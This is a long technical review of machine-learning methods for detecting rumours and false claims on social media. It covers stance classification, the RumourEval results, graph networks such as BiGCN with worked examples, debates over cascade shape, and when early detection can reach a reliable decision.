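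BERT has improved rumour detection less than it has improved other tasks. In *Enhancing Rumor Detection Methods with Propagation Structure Infused Language Model*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three detectors that read whole threads, varying the method that produced each post's starting vector. One detector, BiGCN, had a macro-F1 of 70.8% on PHEME with word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, and 70.3% with BERT. On Twitter15, its accuracy was 84.4% with word2vec and 83.5% with BERT. BERT did better in some other combinations of detector and dataset, but never by much.

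According to Cui and colleagues, BERT is poorly suited to tweets partly because it learned from long, formal texts. Of the 2.8 billion tweets they examined, 58% had fewer than 20 tokens. Tweets are also full of slang, hashtags and emojis, which general models handle badly. Ordinary pretraining also doesn't teach a model how a reply relates to the post it answers. Cui and colleagues therefore continued the pretraining on about 200,000 unlabelled Twitter threads. For pairs of posts, the model had to predict whether one was the source of the other's thread, whether both belonged to the same line of conversation, and whether one replied directly to the other. This raised the accuracy of existing methods by 1.0 to 3.7 percentage points, which suggests that the relation between posts contains information that their separate wordings do not.

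### What the words cannot show

The wording of a post can show that its author lacks confirmation, as when it says "reports say" or "unconfirmed", or names no source. It seldom shows whether the claim is true. Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues (2017) give two example tweets in *SemEval-2017 Task 8*. One reads "Hostage-taker in supermarket siege killed, reports say", and the other says excitedly that Prince is "rumoured to be performing in Toronto today". Both tweets make clear that the information came from others, but the first claim was true and the second was false.

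A fine-tuned model cannot check what happened at the supermarket or the concert hall. It can use associations from its pretraining, which may help with an old rumour about a famous person. It can also use patterns from its training posts, but these may reflect the particular stories in those posts more than falsehood in general, as Prince's name does in PHEME.

Even the easier task of telling rumours from non-rumours depends on context that may be missing from the post. *RAAR* (2026) includes PHEME posts that sound alike but have different labels. A plain notice of a lockdown is labelled a non-rumour, while a post stating that there had been no shooting inside a mall is labelled a rumour. To label the second post correctly, a reader has to infer from the denial that others had been talking about a shooting. One language model in the study did not make this inference and relied on surface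 signs of credibility, such as definitive wording and named sources.

Emotional language is an unreliable clue because many people write emotionally about things that really happened. *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (2026) instructs a language model to treat such language as only weak evidence, and contradiction with known facts as stronger evidence.

### Posts that ask "is this true?"

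Other users can supply some of the missing context by expressing doubt. In *Enquiring Minds*, Zhao, Resnick and Mei (2015) used this idea to build a detector that looks for disputed factual claims but does not try to decide which are true.

Their program first searches the stream of tweets for phrases that people use to question a claim, such as "Is this true?" and "Really?". It then groups similar posts into clusters. A simple way to measure similarity is to divide the number of words two posts share by the number of distinct words across both, so two posts that share six of eight distinct words score 0.75. From each cluster the program extracts the wording that most of the posts share, which is usually the claim, and uses it to find other posts that repeat the claim without questioning it. Finally, a classifier ranks the enlarged clusters by how likely they are to contain a disputed claim,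 using features such as the share of posts that express doubt.

On a typical day, about a third of the 50 highest-ranked clusters were rumours. That precision would be far too low for automatic warnings, but it is useful to a journalist or fact-checker, who would read about three summaries for each rumour found. The method also needs no keywords in advance, so it can pick up new stories.

Only a small minority of the posts about a rumour contain an enquiry phrase, but for many rumours a few appear early, so the detector can find these rumours before anyone posts a correction. It still has to wait for somebody to ask, as Kochkina and colleagues point out in *All-in-one*, so it misses any rumour that people accept without question. Hand-written phrases also do not carry over well to other material. Kochkina and colleagues mention a later classifier that reads each post in the context of earlier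 posts about the same event and found a much larger share of the rumours.

### Stance, reply by reply

Enquiry phrases pick out only one kind of reaction, while stance classification labels every post in a thread. In the invented thread below, the rumour is that a bridge has collapsed.

| Post | Answers | Content | Stance |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1 | – | The bridge on Mill Street has collapsed | Support |
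| 2 | 1 | A request for the source of the report | Query |
| 3 | 1 | The writer drove across it five minutes ago | Deny |
| 4 | 3 | "Exactly" | Deny |
| 5 | 3 | The writer's cousin saw it fall | Support |
| 6 | 1 | A hope that nobody is hurt | Comment |

Post 3 denies the rumour without using "not" or "false", so a classifier has to infer the denial from the fact that nobody can drive across a collapsed bridge. Post 4 is a single word of agreement, and it denies the rumour only because post 3 does. Post 6 gives no opinion, although its author probably believes the report. Derczynski and colleagues note that comments often express support implicitly.

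Researchers usually classify stance because it may help predict veracity. After the 2010 earthquake in Chile, Castillo and colleagues found that Twitter users questioned information that proved false much more than information that proved true. A veracity classifier can therefore use the proportion of replies taking each stance as features. For the five replies about the bridge, these are 40% denying the rumour and 20% each querying it, supporting it and commenting. NileTMRG, a system from the 2017 RumourEval competition, combined such proportions with the words of the tweet and whether it contained links and hashtags.

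But in these proportions, an eyewitness counts the same as a stranger who is guessing. In the bridge thread, post 3 is better evidence than post 4, which only repeats it, and a count cannot show whether post 3 or the cousin in post 5 is right.

### The RumourEval competitions

RumourEval compared research teams' systems on stance and veracity, using the same threads for every team. Eight teams entered the stance task in 2017. The best system was 78.4% accurate, but labelling every post a comment would have scored 74.1%, and half of the teams did worse than that. Because three-quarters of the test posts are comments, accuracy is a poor measure of how well the systems recognise denials and queries, which matter most for veracity.

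The winning team, Turing, treated each line of conversation as a sequence. It used an LSTM, a neural network that reads items in order and carries information forward, so its classification of a reply like "Exactly" could depend on the tweets before it. Most of the other teams classified each tweet by itself. The task is also hard for people. The crowd workers who supplied the labels agreed on 81.1% of source tweets but only 62.2% of replies.

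Derczynski and colleagues report that no team in the veracity task beat the baseline. The baseline scored 0.571, and the two best systems that used no outside material scored 0.536. The test set had only 28 rumours, so the difference is one rumour.

The baseline of 0.571 is puzzling. It is supposed to be the score for always giving the most common answer, but eight of the rumours were true, twelve were false and eight were unverified. Always answering "true" would therefore score 0.286, the figure that Kochkina and colleagues give, and always answering "false" would score 0.429. Always answering "true" would score 0.571 only if the unverified rumours also counted as correct. The systems may have done better than the official comparison implies, but being right about 15 of 28 rumours is weak evidence of skill.

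In *RumourEval 2019*, the organisers (Gorrell, Bontcheva and colleagues, 2018) then planned a larger edition that would keep both tasks and add threads from Reddit, where discussions often run longer than on Twitter. Gorrell, Kochkina and Liakata (2019) report in *SemEval-2019 Task 7* that the 2019 competition received 22 submissions, 70% more than the first.

### Learning three tasks together

When a system classifies stance first and veracity second, errors from the first step carry over to the second. If it mistakes a sarcastic denial for support, the veracity classifier receives a wrong count of supporting and denying replies. *All-in-one* avoids this by training one network on rumour detection, stance and veracity at the same time, an approach known as multi-task learning.

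The network divides each thread into branches that run from the source post to a final reply. The bridge thread has four branches (posts 1–2, 1–3–4, 1–3–5 and 1–6). The network represents each post by the average of its word vectors and feeds each branch through an LSTM shared by all three tasks, followed by separate layers for each task. The stance layers label every post, while the detection and veracity layers each give one answer at the end of the branch. For these two tasks, a vote across the branches determines the answer for the thread.

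Training minimises the sum of the errors on the three tasks. Most PHEME threads have no stance labels, so the program leaves out the stance error for those threads. The threads with stance labels still help the shared LSTM, because it has to represent denials and queries to predict stance well, and the veracity layers can use the same information.

Kochkina and colleagues tested the network on PHEME with an event-separated split. The table gives macro-F1 for veracity.

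| Model | Five largest events | All nine events |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always "true" | 0.226 | 0.205 |
| NileTMRG, rebuilt | 0.339 | 0.297 |
| LSTM trained on veracity only | 0.336 | 0.259 |
| Veracity and stance | 0.376 | 0.318 |
| Veracity and detection | 0.373 | 0.345 |
| All three tasks | 0.396 | 0.405 |

Adding stance helped in both settings, and adding both stance and rumour detection helped more. Some of the gain may come from having more data. The detection task adds about 4,000 non-rumour threads that can't be used to train on veracity alone, and over all nine events it helped more than stance did.

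The scores are still low. Trained on all three tasks, the network was 49.2% accurate on the five largest events, slightly below the 51.1% that a program would get by labelling every rumour "true". The network found few of the false rumours, though such a program would find none. Its F1 for false rumours was 0.36 on the Germanwings crash, between 0.15 and 0.23 on three other events, and zero on Ferguson, where only eight rumours were false.

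### Stance classification in 2026

Stance is still hard to classify, even with newer language models. Lee and colleagues took 900 Reddit comments on three misleading claims, including one about who owns California's water, and labelled each as expressing belief in the claim, correcting it or doing neither. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on part of the comments, had a macro-F1 of 0.62 on the rest, compared with 0.50 for the best LLM prompted with the same general labels for every claim. The difference was largest for belief, where RoBERTa's F1 was 0.52. Corrections are easier to classify, with an F1 of 0.71, because people who correct a claim tend to cite evidence or contradict it openly.

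Two features of the study favoured the fine-tuned model. Its training and test comments concerned the same three claims, so it had been trained on 240 examples of how people discuss each one. The annotators also defined belief unusually broadly. For the claim that Donald Trump had told Americans to drink or inject bleach, they counted ridicule and political jokes as belief. A model can learn such a convention through fine-tuning, but an instruction to find comments that spread misinformation doesn't convey it. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning works on a known rumour, but weaker evidence that it works on a new one.

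*TruthStance* (2026), which covers conversations on Truth Social, notes that stance classifiers trained on existing datasets often do poorly on other material. It also stresses that one cannot reliably judge a reply deep in a thread without the replies between it and the original post. Lee and colleagues' annotators read each comment without its thread, which may explain some of their disagreements over sarcasm.

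Another recent approach takes account of who is replying. *Effective and Efficient Rumor Assertion Over Large-Scale Social Networks (Technical Report)* (2026) uses a ready-made language model to infer whether a comment agrees or disagrees with a claim. A user counts as right if they supported a true claim or opposed a false one in the training data. The method adds up this evidence, giving more weight to comments with a clear stance, and converts it into probabilities with the formula (N⁺ + 1) / (N⁺ + N⁻ + 2), where N⁺ is the evidence for and N⁻ the evidence against. For example, three pieces of evidence for and one against give 0.67, and a user with no record starts at 0.5.

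This could reduce the problem of counting every reply equally, since a denial from someone who is usually right would carry more weight. But it helps only with users who have commented on earlier claims. A witness who was on the bridge but had never commented on a claim before would start at 0.5, like anyone else without a record.

### Denials come late

All these methods depend on replies that express doubt, and there may be few of these early on. In their survey, Zubiaga and colleagues report that users tend to support unverified rumours at first and only later move towards supporting the true ones and debunking the false ones. The balance also varies widely between events. False rumours about the Chilean earthquake drew about one debunking tweet for every supporting one, while three false rumours about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing drew 5, 18 and 44 supporting tweets for every one against.

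Suppose a classifier reads the first ten tweets that take a side, and denials are spread evenly through the discussion. The chance that at least one of the ten is a denial is 84% if supporting tweets outnumber denials by 5 to 1, 42% at 18 to 1, and 20% at 44 to 1. The real chances would be lower, because denials are more common towards the end.

Queries arrive sooner than denials because people don't need evidence to ask for a source. They can help a classifier recognise a rumour early, but people also question surprising reports that turn out to be true. A well-founded denial is better evidence that a claim is false, but somebody usually has to establish the facts before writing one. In PHEME, this took 14 hours or more for the median false rumour. By then, replies may make a classifier's verdict much more reliable, but the verdict comes too late for most readers.

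## Can the way a post spreads reveal that it is a rumour?

Somebody who makes up a rumour can choose its wording but has little control over how other people share it and reply to it. If rumours on unrelated topics produce similar patterns of sharing and reply, a classifier could learn those patterns and recognise rumours about new topics. Researchers have worked on this hypothesis since the early 2010s. The evidence for it is stronger for replies than for reshares, and the most accurate classifiers use both the patterns and the words of the posts.

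### Measuring a cascade

The depth of a cascade is the number of steps in its longest chain of reshares. Its maximum breadth is the largest number of people at the same distance from the original post. Structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of people in the cascade. If 99 people reshare a post directly from its author, the depth is 1, the maximum breadth is 99 and the structural virality is 1.98. If they instead reshare it in a single chain, each from the person before, the depth is 99, the maximum breadth is 1 and the structural virality is 33.7.

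Vosoughi and colleagues reported that false claims spread more deeply and broadly than true ones on Twitter, and *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) found longer average paths for fake news on Weibo. But individual cascades vary widely. In the Weibo paper's examples, a true story with 630 posts and a fake one with 600 both had a structural virality of about 2, which means that nearly everyone reshared directly from the source.

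Findings on timing conflict. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) found that false content in Chilean tweets took two hours to reach the size that true content reached in six. *Network Inference from a Mixture of Diffusion Models for Fake News Mitigation* (2020) instead found longer average gaps between posts in fake cascades. Speed may still help a classifier on one kind of material, but a rule that treats fast spread as a sign of falsehood would fail on another.

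### From time curves to reply trees

Early classifiers used how activity rose and fell over time. Two stories may each attract 1,000 posts, one in a single burst and the other in ten smaller bursts over a week. Features that describe the pattern of activity can distinguish these stories even though their total counts are the same. Sejeong Kwon and colleagues (2013) used temporal features with a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees.

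Jing Ma and colleagues (2015) extended the idea to other hand-chosen features by recording how each one changed over the life of a story. For example, the share of posts with a question mark might rise from 5% in one period to 25% in the next. They used these measurements to train a linear support vector machine, which finds the weights that leave the widest gap between two classes.

In 2016, Ma and colleagues replaced the hand-chosen features with a recurrent neural network, which processes the text of successive groups of posts in order. At step t, a simple version computes a summary of the posts so far, hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁), where xₜ represents the new posts, hₜ₋₁ is the previous summary, and W and U are weights set by training. The function tanh keeps each number in the summary between −1 and 1. Such a network can learn to treat doubt that follows confident claims differently from doubt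 at the start, but its input doesn't show which post each reply answers.

A tree kernel is a function that measures how similar two trees of posts are. Suppose a new tree has a similarity of 0.8 to a known false rumour and 0.3 to a known true one. If both examples have equal weight, the score for "false" is higher by 0.5. The 2017 method of Ma and colleagues adds up such comparisons over many labelled trees. This takes a lot of computation, since the 4,664 trees in Weibo16 form almost 11 million pairs. *A Kernel of Truth* (Rosenfeld, Szanto and Parkes, 2020) applied graph kernels to the pattern of diffusion, to see whether it could indicate veracity without the text of the posts.

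Ma, Gao and Wong (2018), in *Rumor Detection on Twitter with Tree-structured Recursive Neural Networks*, went back to neural networks but structured them to follow the reply tree. Their bottom-up version starts with the last replies and combines them into the posts they answer, until it reaches the source post. The top-down version starts at the source and passes information along each branch of replies.

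The table shows how accuracy rose on the two four-class Twitter datasets. The figure for the recurrent network comes from *TRGCN* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The others come from *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Bi-Directional Graph Convolutional Networks* (Bian, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), which introduced BiGCN, the last method listed.

| Method | Twitter15 | Twitter16 |
|---|---:|---:|
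| Decision tree with hand-chosen features (2011) | 45.4% | 47.3% |
| Features as time series (2015) | 54.4% | 57.4% |
| Recurrent network (2016) | 64.1% | 63.3% |
| Tree kernel (2017) | 75.0% | 73.2% |
| Recursive network on trees (2018) | 72.3% | 73.7% |
| BiGCN (2020) | 88.6% | 88.0% |

The time-series method, the recurrent network and the tree kernel each added between six and eleven points. The recursive network did about as well as the tree kernel, and BiGCN brought the largest gain, about 14 points on both datasets. The scores for older methods are only approximate. On Weibo16, Bian and colleagues report that the time-series method correctly classified 93% of false rumours and 5% of the other posts. Because the two classes are almost equal in size, this implies an accuracy of about 49%, but the same table lists 88.5%.

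### How BiGCN reads a thread

BiGCN is a graph convolutional network. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links. The network repeatedly updates the numbers attached to each node using those of its neighbours. Here the nodes are posts, and the links join each post to its replies and retweets. A post's starting numbers are TF-IDF values, one for each of 5,000 words. A value is high when the word is frequent in the post but rare in the whole collection.

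Two networks read the same tree in opposite directions. In the top-down network, each post receives information from the post it answers, so the source influences its replies. In the bottom-up network, each post receives information from its replies, so the replies influence the source. One layer of either network computes

H′ = σ(ÂHW)

where:

- H is a table of numbers with one row per post and one column per feature.
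- W is a table of weights that combines the features into new ones, in the same way for every post. Training sets these weights, separately for each network.
- Â is a table with one row and one column per post. It determines how much each post keeps of its own numbers and how much it receives from its neighbours.
- σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.
- H′ is the revised table, which becomes the input to the next layer.

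To build Â, the program starts with a table A that has a 1 in row i and column j if post i receives information from post j, and 0 otherwise. It adds 1 to each diagonal entry to link each post to itself. It then divides the entry in row i and column j by √(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ is the total of row i. This scaling prevents enormous numbers for posts with hundreds of replies. For the bottom-up network, the program swaps the rows and columns of A before adding the self-links and scaling.

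Each network has two layers, so information travels at most two steps along the links, and the source post would have no direct influence on a reply five steps away. To give it that influence, Bian and colleagues attach the source's original features to every post after the first layer, and the source's first-layer features after the second.

The program then averages the rows for all posts (mean pooling), which turns a thread of any length into a list of fixed length. It joins the averages from the two networks, passes them through ordinary neural layers, and uses softmax to give each class a probability. It labels the thread with the most probable class. During training, the program randomly deletes 20% of the links on each pass through the data so that the networks rely less on the exact shape of particular trees.

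### One layer by hand

Suppose that post 1 is the source, posts 2 and 3 reply to it, and post 4 replies to post 3. Each post has a single number that measures how much doubt it expresses: 1 for post 1, 2 for post 2, 0 for post 3 and 1 for post 4. To keep the arithmetic simple, W is 1 in both networks and the example leaves out the extra copy of the source's features.

In the top-down network, post 1 receives only its own number, so its row total is 1. Each of the others receives its own number and that of the post it answers, so their row totals are 2. The new value for post 3 is

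0 / √(2 × 2) + 1 / √(2 × 1) = 0.71.

In the bottom-up network, post 1 receives its own number and those of two replies, so its row total is 3. The row total is 2 for post 3, which has one reply, and 1 for posts 2 and 4, which have none. The new value for post 1 is

1 / √(3 × 3) + 2 / √(3 × 1) + 0 / √(3 × 2) = 1.49.

Now suppose that post 3 is a flat denial instead of a neutral comment, its number is 4 instead of 0, and nothing else changes.

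| Post | Top-down, neutral reply | Top-down, denial | Bottom-up, neutral reply | Bottom-up, denial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (source) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 (changed) | 0.71 | 2.71 | 0.71 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.98 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 2.21 |

The denial affects post 4 in the top-down network, because post 4 answers it, and affects the source in the bottom-up network. Suppose the last layer turns the averages into a label by adding them and subtracting 3 to get a score for "false", while the score for "true" is always 0. Softmax then converts the scores into a probability that the rumour is false, which is 33% with the neutral comment and 77% with the denial. The weights are invented, but a trained network works in the same way with many more numbers.

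The averages also depend on which post each reply answers. If post 4 replied to the source instead of the denial, with the numbers unchanged, the top-down average would fall from 1.98 to 1.66 and the bottom-up average would rise from 2.21 to 2.69. A classifier that only averaged the four posts' numbers would give the same result for both threads.

### How well BiGCN does

Bian and colleagues divided each dataset randomly into five parts and tested on each part in turn. BiGCN was 88.6% accurate on Twitter15, 88.0% on Twitter16 and 96.1% on Weibo16. The random splits did not separate events, so posts about the same event could appear in both the training and test data. When the researchers removed the extra copies of the source's features, accuracy fell on all three datasets. Using both directions was always better than using only one or ignoring direction.

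Later researchers got lower scores from the same method. *RumorGuard* (Xia and Jia, 2026) reports 83.7% on Twitter15, 83.2% on Twitter16 and 89.6% on Weibo16, again with random five-way splits and TF-IDF features. Cui and colleagues, also using TF-IDF, got 81.8%, 84.7% and 93.1% on the same datasets. Differences in the data may explain part of the gap. The Twitter15 trees average 223 posts in the original paper but only 31 in the version Cui and colleagues used, which presumably leaves out most of the plain retweets. Settings and the choice of random split can also affect the scores. On Twitter15, the three estimates for this one method span almost seven percentage points, which is more than the improvement reported for many new models.

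### Filtering replies with contrastive training

A long thread contains many replies that have nothing to do with whether the claim is true. BiGCN's pooling gives every reply equal weight, so twenty jokes can dilute one well-founded correction. RumorGuard, Xia and Jia's model, is designed to learn which replies matter.

A small graph network first gives each post a score between 0 and 1 for how informative it is. The program then draws three samples of posts from the same thread, two that favour high-scoring posts and one that favours low-scoring ones. A graph network turns each sample into a vector.

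The model learns from these samples by contrastive training, which makes some vectors more alike and others less so. The two high-scoring samples should be similar to each other and different from the low-scoring ones. If s is the similarity of the two high-scoring samples and c is the similarity of one of them to a low-scoring sample, the error is

−ln [e^(s/τ) / (e^(s/τ) + e^(c/τ))]

where τ is a fixed number that controls how sharply the error reacts. The full formula adds a term for the low-scoring sample of every other thread in the batch. With s = 0.9 and τ = 0.5, the error is 0.18 if c is 0.1, but 0.51 if c is 0.7. To reduce it, the model has to separate informative posts from the rest. Another contrastive error pushes apart the high-scoring samples of different threads. Training reduces both together with the ordinary classification error. When RumorGuard classifies a thread, it multiplies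 each post's vector by the post's score before pooling, so uninformative replies count for less.

Earlier contrastive methods altered threads at random or by fixed rules. Random deletion can remove the post that started most of the discussion. A rule that keeps only posts with many replies can discard one with few replies that connects two parts of the thread. RumorGuard instead learns from the training data what to keep.

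| Dataset | BiGCN, as re-run by Xia and Jia | Best earlier model in their comparison | RumorGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Twitter15 | 83.7% | 87.8% | 88.3% |
| Twitter16 | 83.2% | 87.4% | 88.2% |
| Weibo16 | 89.6% | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| Weibo21 | 80.5% | 86.2% | 87.1% |
| PolitiFact | 87.9% | 89.5% | 92.0% |

Weibo21 is a newer Chinese dataset covering nine subject areas, and PolitiFact contains 314 news stories. Xia and Jia used the same random splits for every model and tuned each one, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But RumorGuard's lead over the best earlier model is small, at about eight posts out of 1,490 on Twitter15. The accuracy Bian and colleagues originally reported for BiGCN is slightly higher than RumorGuard's on both Twitter15 and Weibo16, so it is hard to say how much the field has progressed in six years.

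The PolitiFact result also looks unstable. Removing either of the two contrastive errors lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 82.2%, well below plain BiGCN. Xia and Jia take this as evidence that the two errors together prevent overfitting when data are scarce. The dataset has only 314 stories, so chance could also explain part of the drop.

In one false rumour from Weibo21, RumorGuard scored three replies that directly exposed the falsehood higher than any other post, including the source. This suggests that the filter can find useful corrections, but it is only one example. In this case, the model also relied more on what people had written than on the shape of the propagation tree.

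### Looking further along the tree

Yan and colleagues introduced TRGCN to address the short range of graph networks. In one thread from Twitter15, they found that posts five steps from the source still started large new branches. A two-layer network can't connect such posts directly to the source.

TRGCN therefore passes the output of a graph layer to a Transformer, the kind of network behind most modern language models. For each post, the Transformer computes a weight for every other post in the thread, however far apart the posts are, and takes a weighted average of their vectors. The program adds numbers that encode each post's depth, because the Transformer would otherwise ignore position. Another graph layer then processes the result.

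Yan and colleagues report accuracies of 89.4% on Twitter15 and 90.1% on Twitter16, but they do not state how they split the data. Their scores for some older methods match those of Bian and colleagues to the last digit, which suggests that they copied the scores instead of rerunning the methods. This makes the comparison weaker than Xia and Jia's, and it cannot show which of the two new models is better.

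It is also unclear whether links between distant posts help. Xia and Jia tested another Transformer-based model and found it 4.5 points less accurate than RumorGuard on Twitter15 and 6.6 points less on Twitter16. They suggest that the model picks up irrelevant material from distant replies. Another reason for caution is that TRGCN's accuracy on Twitter15 fell to 33.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, when Yan and colleagues used BERT instead of TF-IDF to represent the text. The same substitution made little difference to BiGCN in tests by Cui and colleagues, so the problem may be how TRGCN used BERT.

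### Cascades of equal size

The main objection to using a cascade's shape to detect rumours is that shape depends on size. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, the network researcher Johan Ugander explains that a story must spread broadly, deeply or both to reach many people. If false claims have larger cascades, those cascades will usually be broader and deeper too, even if people pass on true and false claims in the same way.

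Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, tested this with the cascades that Vosoughi and colleagues had collected. According to Orozco Camacho's slides on the paper, the researchers randomly chose a false cascade of the same size for each true one and left out cascades that had no match. After matching, the differences between the two groups in depth, breadth, structural virality and speed almost disappeared.

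An invented example shows why matching cascades by size matters. Suppose that cascades of 10 people have an average depth of 2 and cascades of 1,000 people have an average depth of 6, whether the claim is true or false. If 10% of true cascades and 50% of false ones are the larger size, the average depth is 2.4 for true claims and 4.0 for false ones. The average is higher for false claims only because more of their cascades are large. After matching, both groups have the same mix of sizes and therefore the same average depth.

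When Juul and Ugander applied the method to cascades of videos, images, news stories and petitions, the structural differences between these types remained. This makes it less likely that the result for true and false claims came from a test too weak to detect differences.

In *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul uses a standard epidemic model to explain how the size of cascades could change while their shape does not. At each step, someone who has the story either passes it to someone new or stops spreading it. If each person passes it to R₀ people on average, the chance that the next step is a new share is p = R₀ / (1 + R₀). A cascade of four people always involves three new shares and four people stopping, so the probability of any such cascade contains the factor p³(1 − p)⁴.

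The probabilities of a chain of four people and of a post reshared directly by three people both contain this factor, so it cancels when the two are compared. Raising R₀ from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the factor from 0.0073 to 0.0084 for both. Large cascades become more common, but the mix of shapes among cascades of the same size doesn't change. The findings on Twitter are what one would expect if false claims were more infectious but otherwise spread like true ones.

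The Chilean study offers some independent support. Its reply trees differed significantly in size between true and false content (p ≈ 0.01), and more weakly in depth (p ≈ 0.08) and breadth (p ≈ 0.06). The study did not match trees by size, so the differences in depth and breadth may partly reflect size.

Long chains of resharing are therefore a poor warning sign for a detector. According to Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), Ugander expects that flagging them would slow true and false news equally. A platform that already knows how many people have shared a claim would learn very little more from the shape of its cascade.

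### Reconstructed cascades

The shape of a cascade is partly guesswork, because Twitter and Bluesky record who reshared a post but attribute every reshare to the original author, even if the person saw it through somebody else. Vosoughi and colleagues inferred the chains of reshares from follower networks and timing, assuming that nobody reshares a post from an account they don't follow.

DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, rebuilt more than 40,000 of these cascades with a different method. It gives each earlier poster a probability of having been the source of a reshare:

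p = γF + (1 − γ)T

F is that person's share of the followers of all earlier posters, T is a similar share based on how recently they posted, and γ sets how much weight F gets relative to T. Suppose an author with 900 followers posted 100 seconds ago, and someone with 100 followers reshared the post 10 seconds ago. If T falls with the square of the elapsed time, it is about 0.01 for the author and 0.99 for the resharer. With γ = 0.75, the next reshare has a 68% chance of coming from the author's post. With γ = 0.25, that chance is only 23%, so the next reshare will probably come from the resharer's post and add another step to the cascade's depth.

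DeVerna and colleagues compared nine settings of their method, and the original reconstruction, on depth, maximum breadth and structural virality. Of 135 comparisons, 122 showed a significant difference. For cascades of more than about 100 people, different reconstructions usually shared less than a fifth of their links. The researchers don't claim that their method is more accurate, because nobody can check that without knowing the true paths.

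This uncertainty also affects Juul and Ugander's result, because they used the original reconstruction. A rule that guesses links in the same way for true and false claims could hide real differences between them. But a classifier outside the platform has to work with the same incomplete records, so it could not use those differences either. Reply trees are more reliable because platforms normally record which post each reply answers.

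### What a classifier can still use

Size and speed remain useful if false claims are more infectious. A cascade's final size is unknown early on, but rapid growth suggests that it will be large. Suppose that 30% of the claims under review are false and that false claims are twice as likely as true ones to reach 1,000 people. A claim that reached 1,000 people would then have a 46% chance of being false. That might be enough to send it to a fact-checker sooner, but most such claims would still be true.

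Naumzik and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Detecting False Rumors from Retweet Dynamics on Social Media*, tested whether the spreading process alone can distinguish true rumours from false ones. They used a Hawkes model, in which each retweet temporarily raises the rate of further retweets, and fitted different patterns to true and false rumours. On 13,650 retweet cascades, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of true and false rumours labelled correctly) was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

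This result is better than chance but far too weak to act on automatically. If the classifier correctly labelled 65% of true rumours and 65% of false ones, and one rumour in ten were false, only 17% of the rumours it labelled false would be false.

Information about users can help too, but results vary widely. Bian and colleagues tested an earlier method that uses the characteristics of the users along a post's path. It was 91.6% accurate on Weibo16 but only 47.7% on Twitter15. The Twitter task has four classes instead of two, which accounts for some of the gap. The Weibo data may also make the task easier. If many of its non-rumours come from professional news accounts, a classifier can identify them by learning who usually shares professional news.

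The text of the replies is probably the most valuable source. Cui and colleagues describe replies to rumours as more intense in stance and sentiment than replies to other claims, and a tree shows which post each reply answers. Defenders of BiGCN and its successors can therefore argue that Juul and Ugander's comparison of true and false news left out the text, which these models combine with the shape of the cascade. BiGCN starts with 5,000 word features for every post. It also has to recognise non-rumours and unverified rumours, which Juul and Ugander did not address.

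This is a good defence of the models' accuracy, but it weakens the original hypothesis that the pattern of spreading reveals rumours. Cui and colleagues provide a useful measure of what the network adds. Using a language model they had trained on Twitter threads, they averaged the vectors for all the posts in a thread and gave the average to a simple linear classifier. They then gave vectors from the same language model to BiGCN.

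| Classifier | Twitter15, accuracy | Twitter16, accuracy | PHEME, macro-F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of post vectors | 82.6% | 83.9% | 67.4% |
| BiGCN with the same vectors | 86.6% | 89.2% | 73.2% |

The graph network BiGCN adds four to six points, but the text alone provides most of the performance. Even the simpler classifier benefits indirectly from reply structure, because Cui and colleagues trained the language model to predict which posts belong together. Some of BiGCN's advantage may also come from having more adjustable weights than a linear classifier. Running BiGCN on threads with the reply links scrambled would show whether its advantage comes from the reply structure or the extra weights. If accuracy hardly changed, the network would be learning mainly from the words, including the names and places that tie a rumour to one event.

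## How soon can a classifier reach a reliable decision?

Replies make a classifier more accurate, but a system that waits for them loses some of the benefit of acting early. Several systems try to pick the right moment to decide on each thread. On PHEME, the best-known ones are reported to decide within about six hours, with accuracy close to that of classifiers that use the whole thread. Their results are weaker on other data, and the usual measure of earliness does not show how many minutes or hours a decision took.

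### Fixed deadlines

Researchers use "early detection" for two tasks. In the first, they set detection deadlines, such as 1, 6, 12, 24 and 36 hours after the first post. They give the classifier only the posts published before each deadline and plot its accuracy. In the second, the system reads posts as they arrive and must also determine when to stop and give an answer.

A deadline curve shows how much accuracy improves with waiting, but not when to act on a particular thread. Suppose a classifier labels a thread a rumour after one hour, a non-rumour after six and a rumour again after twelve. Somebody watching at one hour can't know that the label will change. Zeng and Gao (2022) point out in *Early Rumor Detection Using Neural Hawkes Process with a New Benchmark Dataset* that finding the best checkpoint requires the labels from later ones, and by then it is too late to act early.

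Researchers can use past data to choose one deadline for all threads. For the recurrent network that Ma and colleagues introduced in 2016, the best choice was 12 hours. But 12 hours is far too late for a thread in which an eyewitness denies the claim within ten minutes, and it may be too early for one that nobody questions until the next day.

### Which evidence arrives first

*Rumor Detection over Varying Time Windows* (Kwon, Cha and Jung, 2017) compared four types of features over periods from 3 to 56 days. The study used 60 rumours and 51 non-rumours that circulated on Twitter between 2006 and 2009, and counted a claim as a rumour only if it proved false or remained unresolved.

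| Features | After 3 days | Over longer periods |
|---|---|---|
| Users, such as follower counts | F1 of 0.76 | Performance falls |
| Language, such as words of doubt | F1 of at least 0.80 | F1 stays between 0.80 and 0.86 |
| Network of users who spread the story | Poor | F1 rises to 0.79 |
| Rise and fall of activity | Not available | F1 of 0.88 at 56 days |

The pattern of activity takes longest to appear because its main clue is that rumours tended to return in several waves, while most news stories peaked once. A second wave isn't visible in the first few days.

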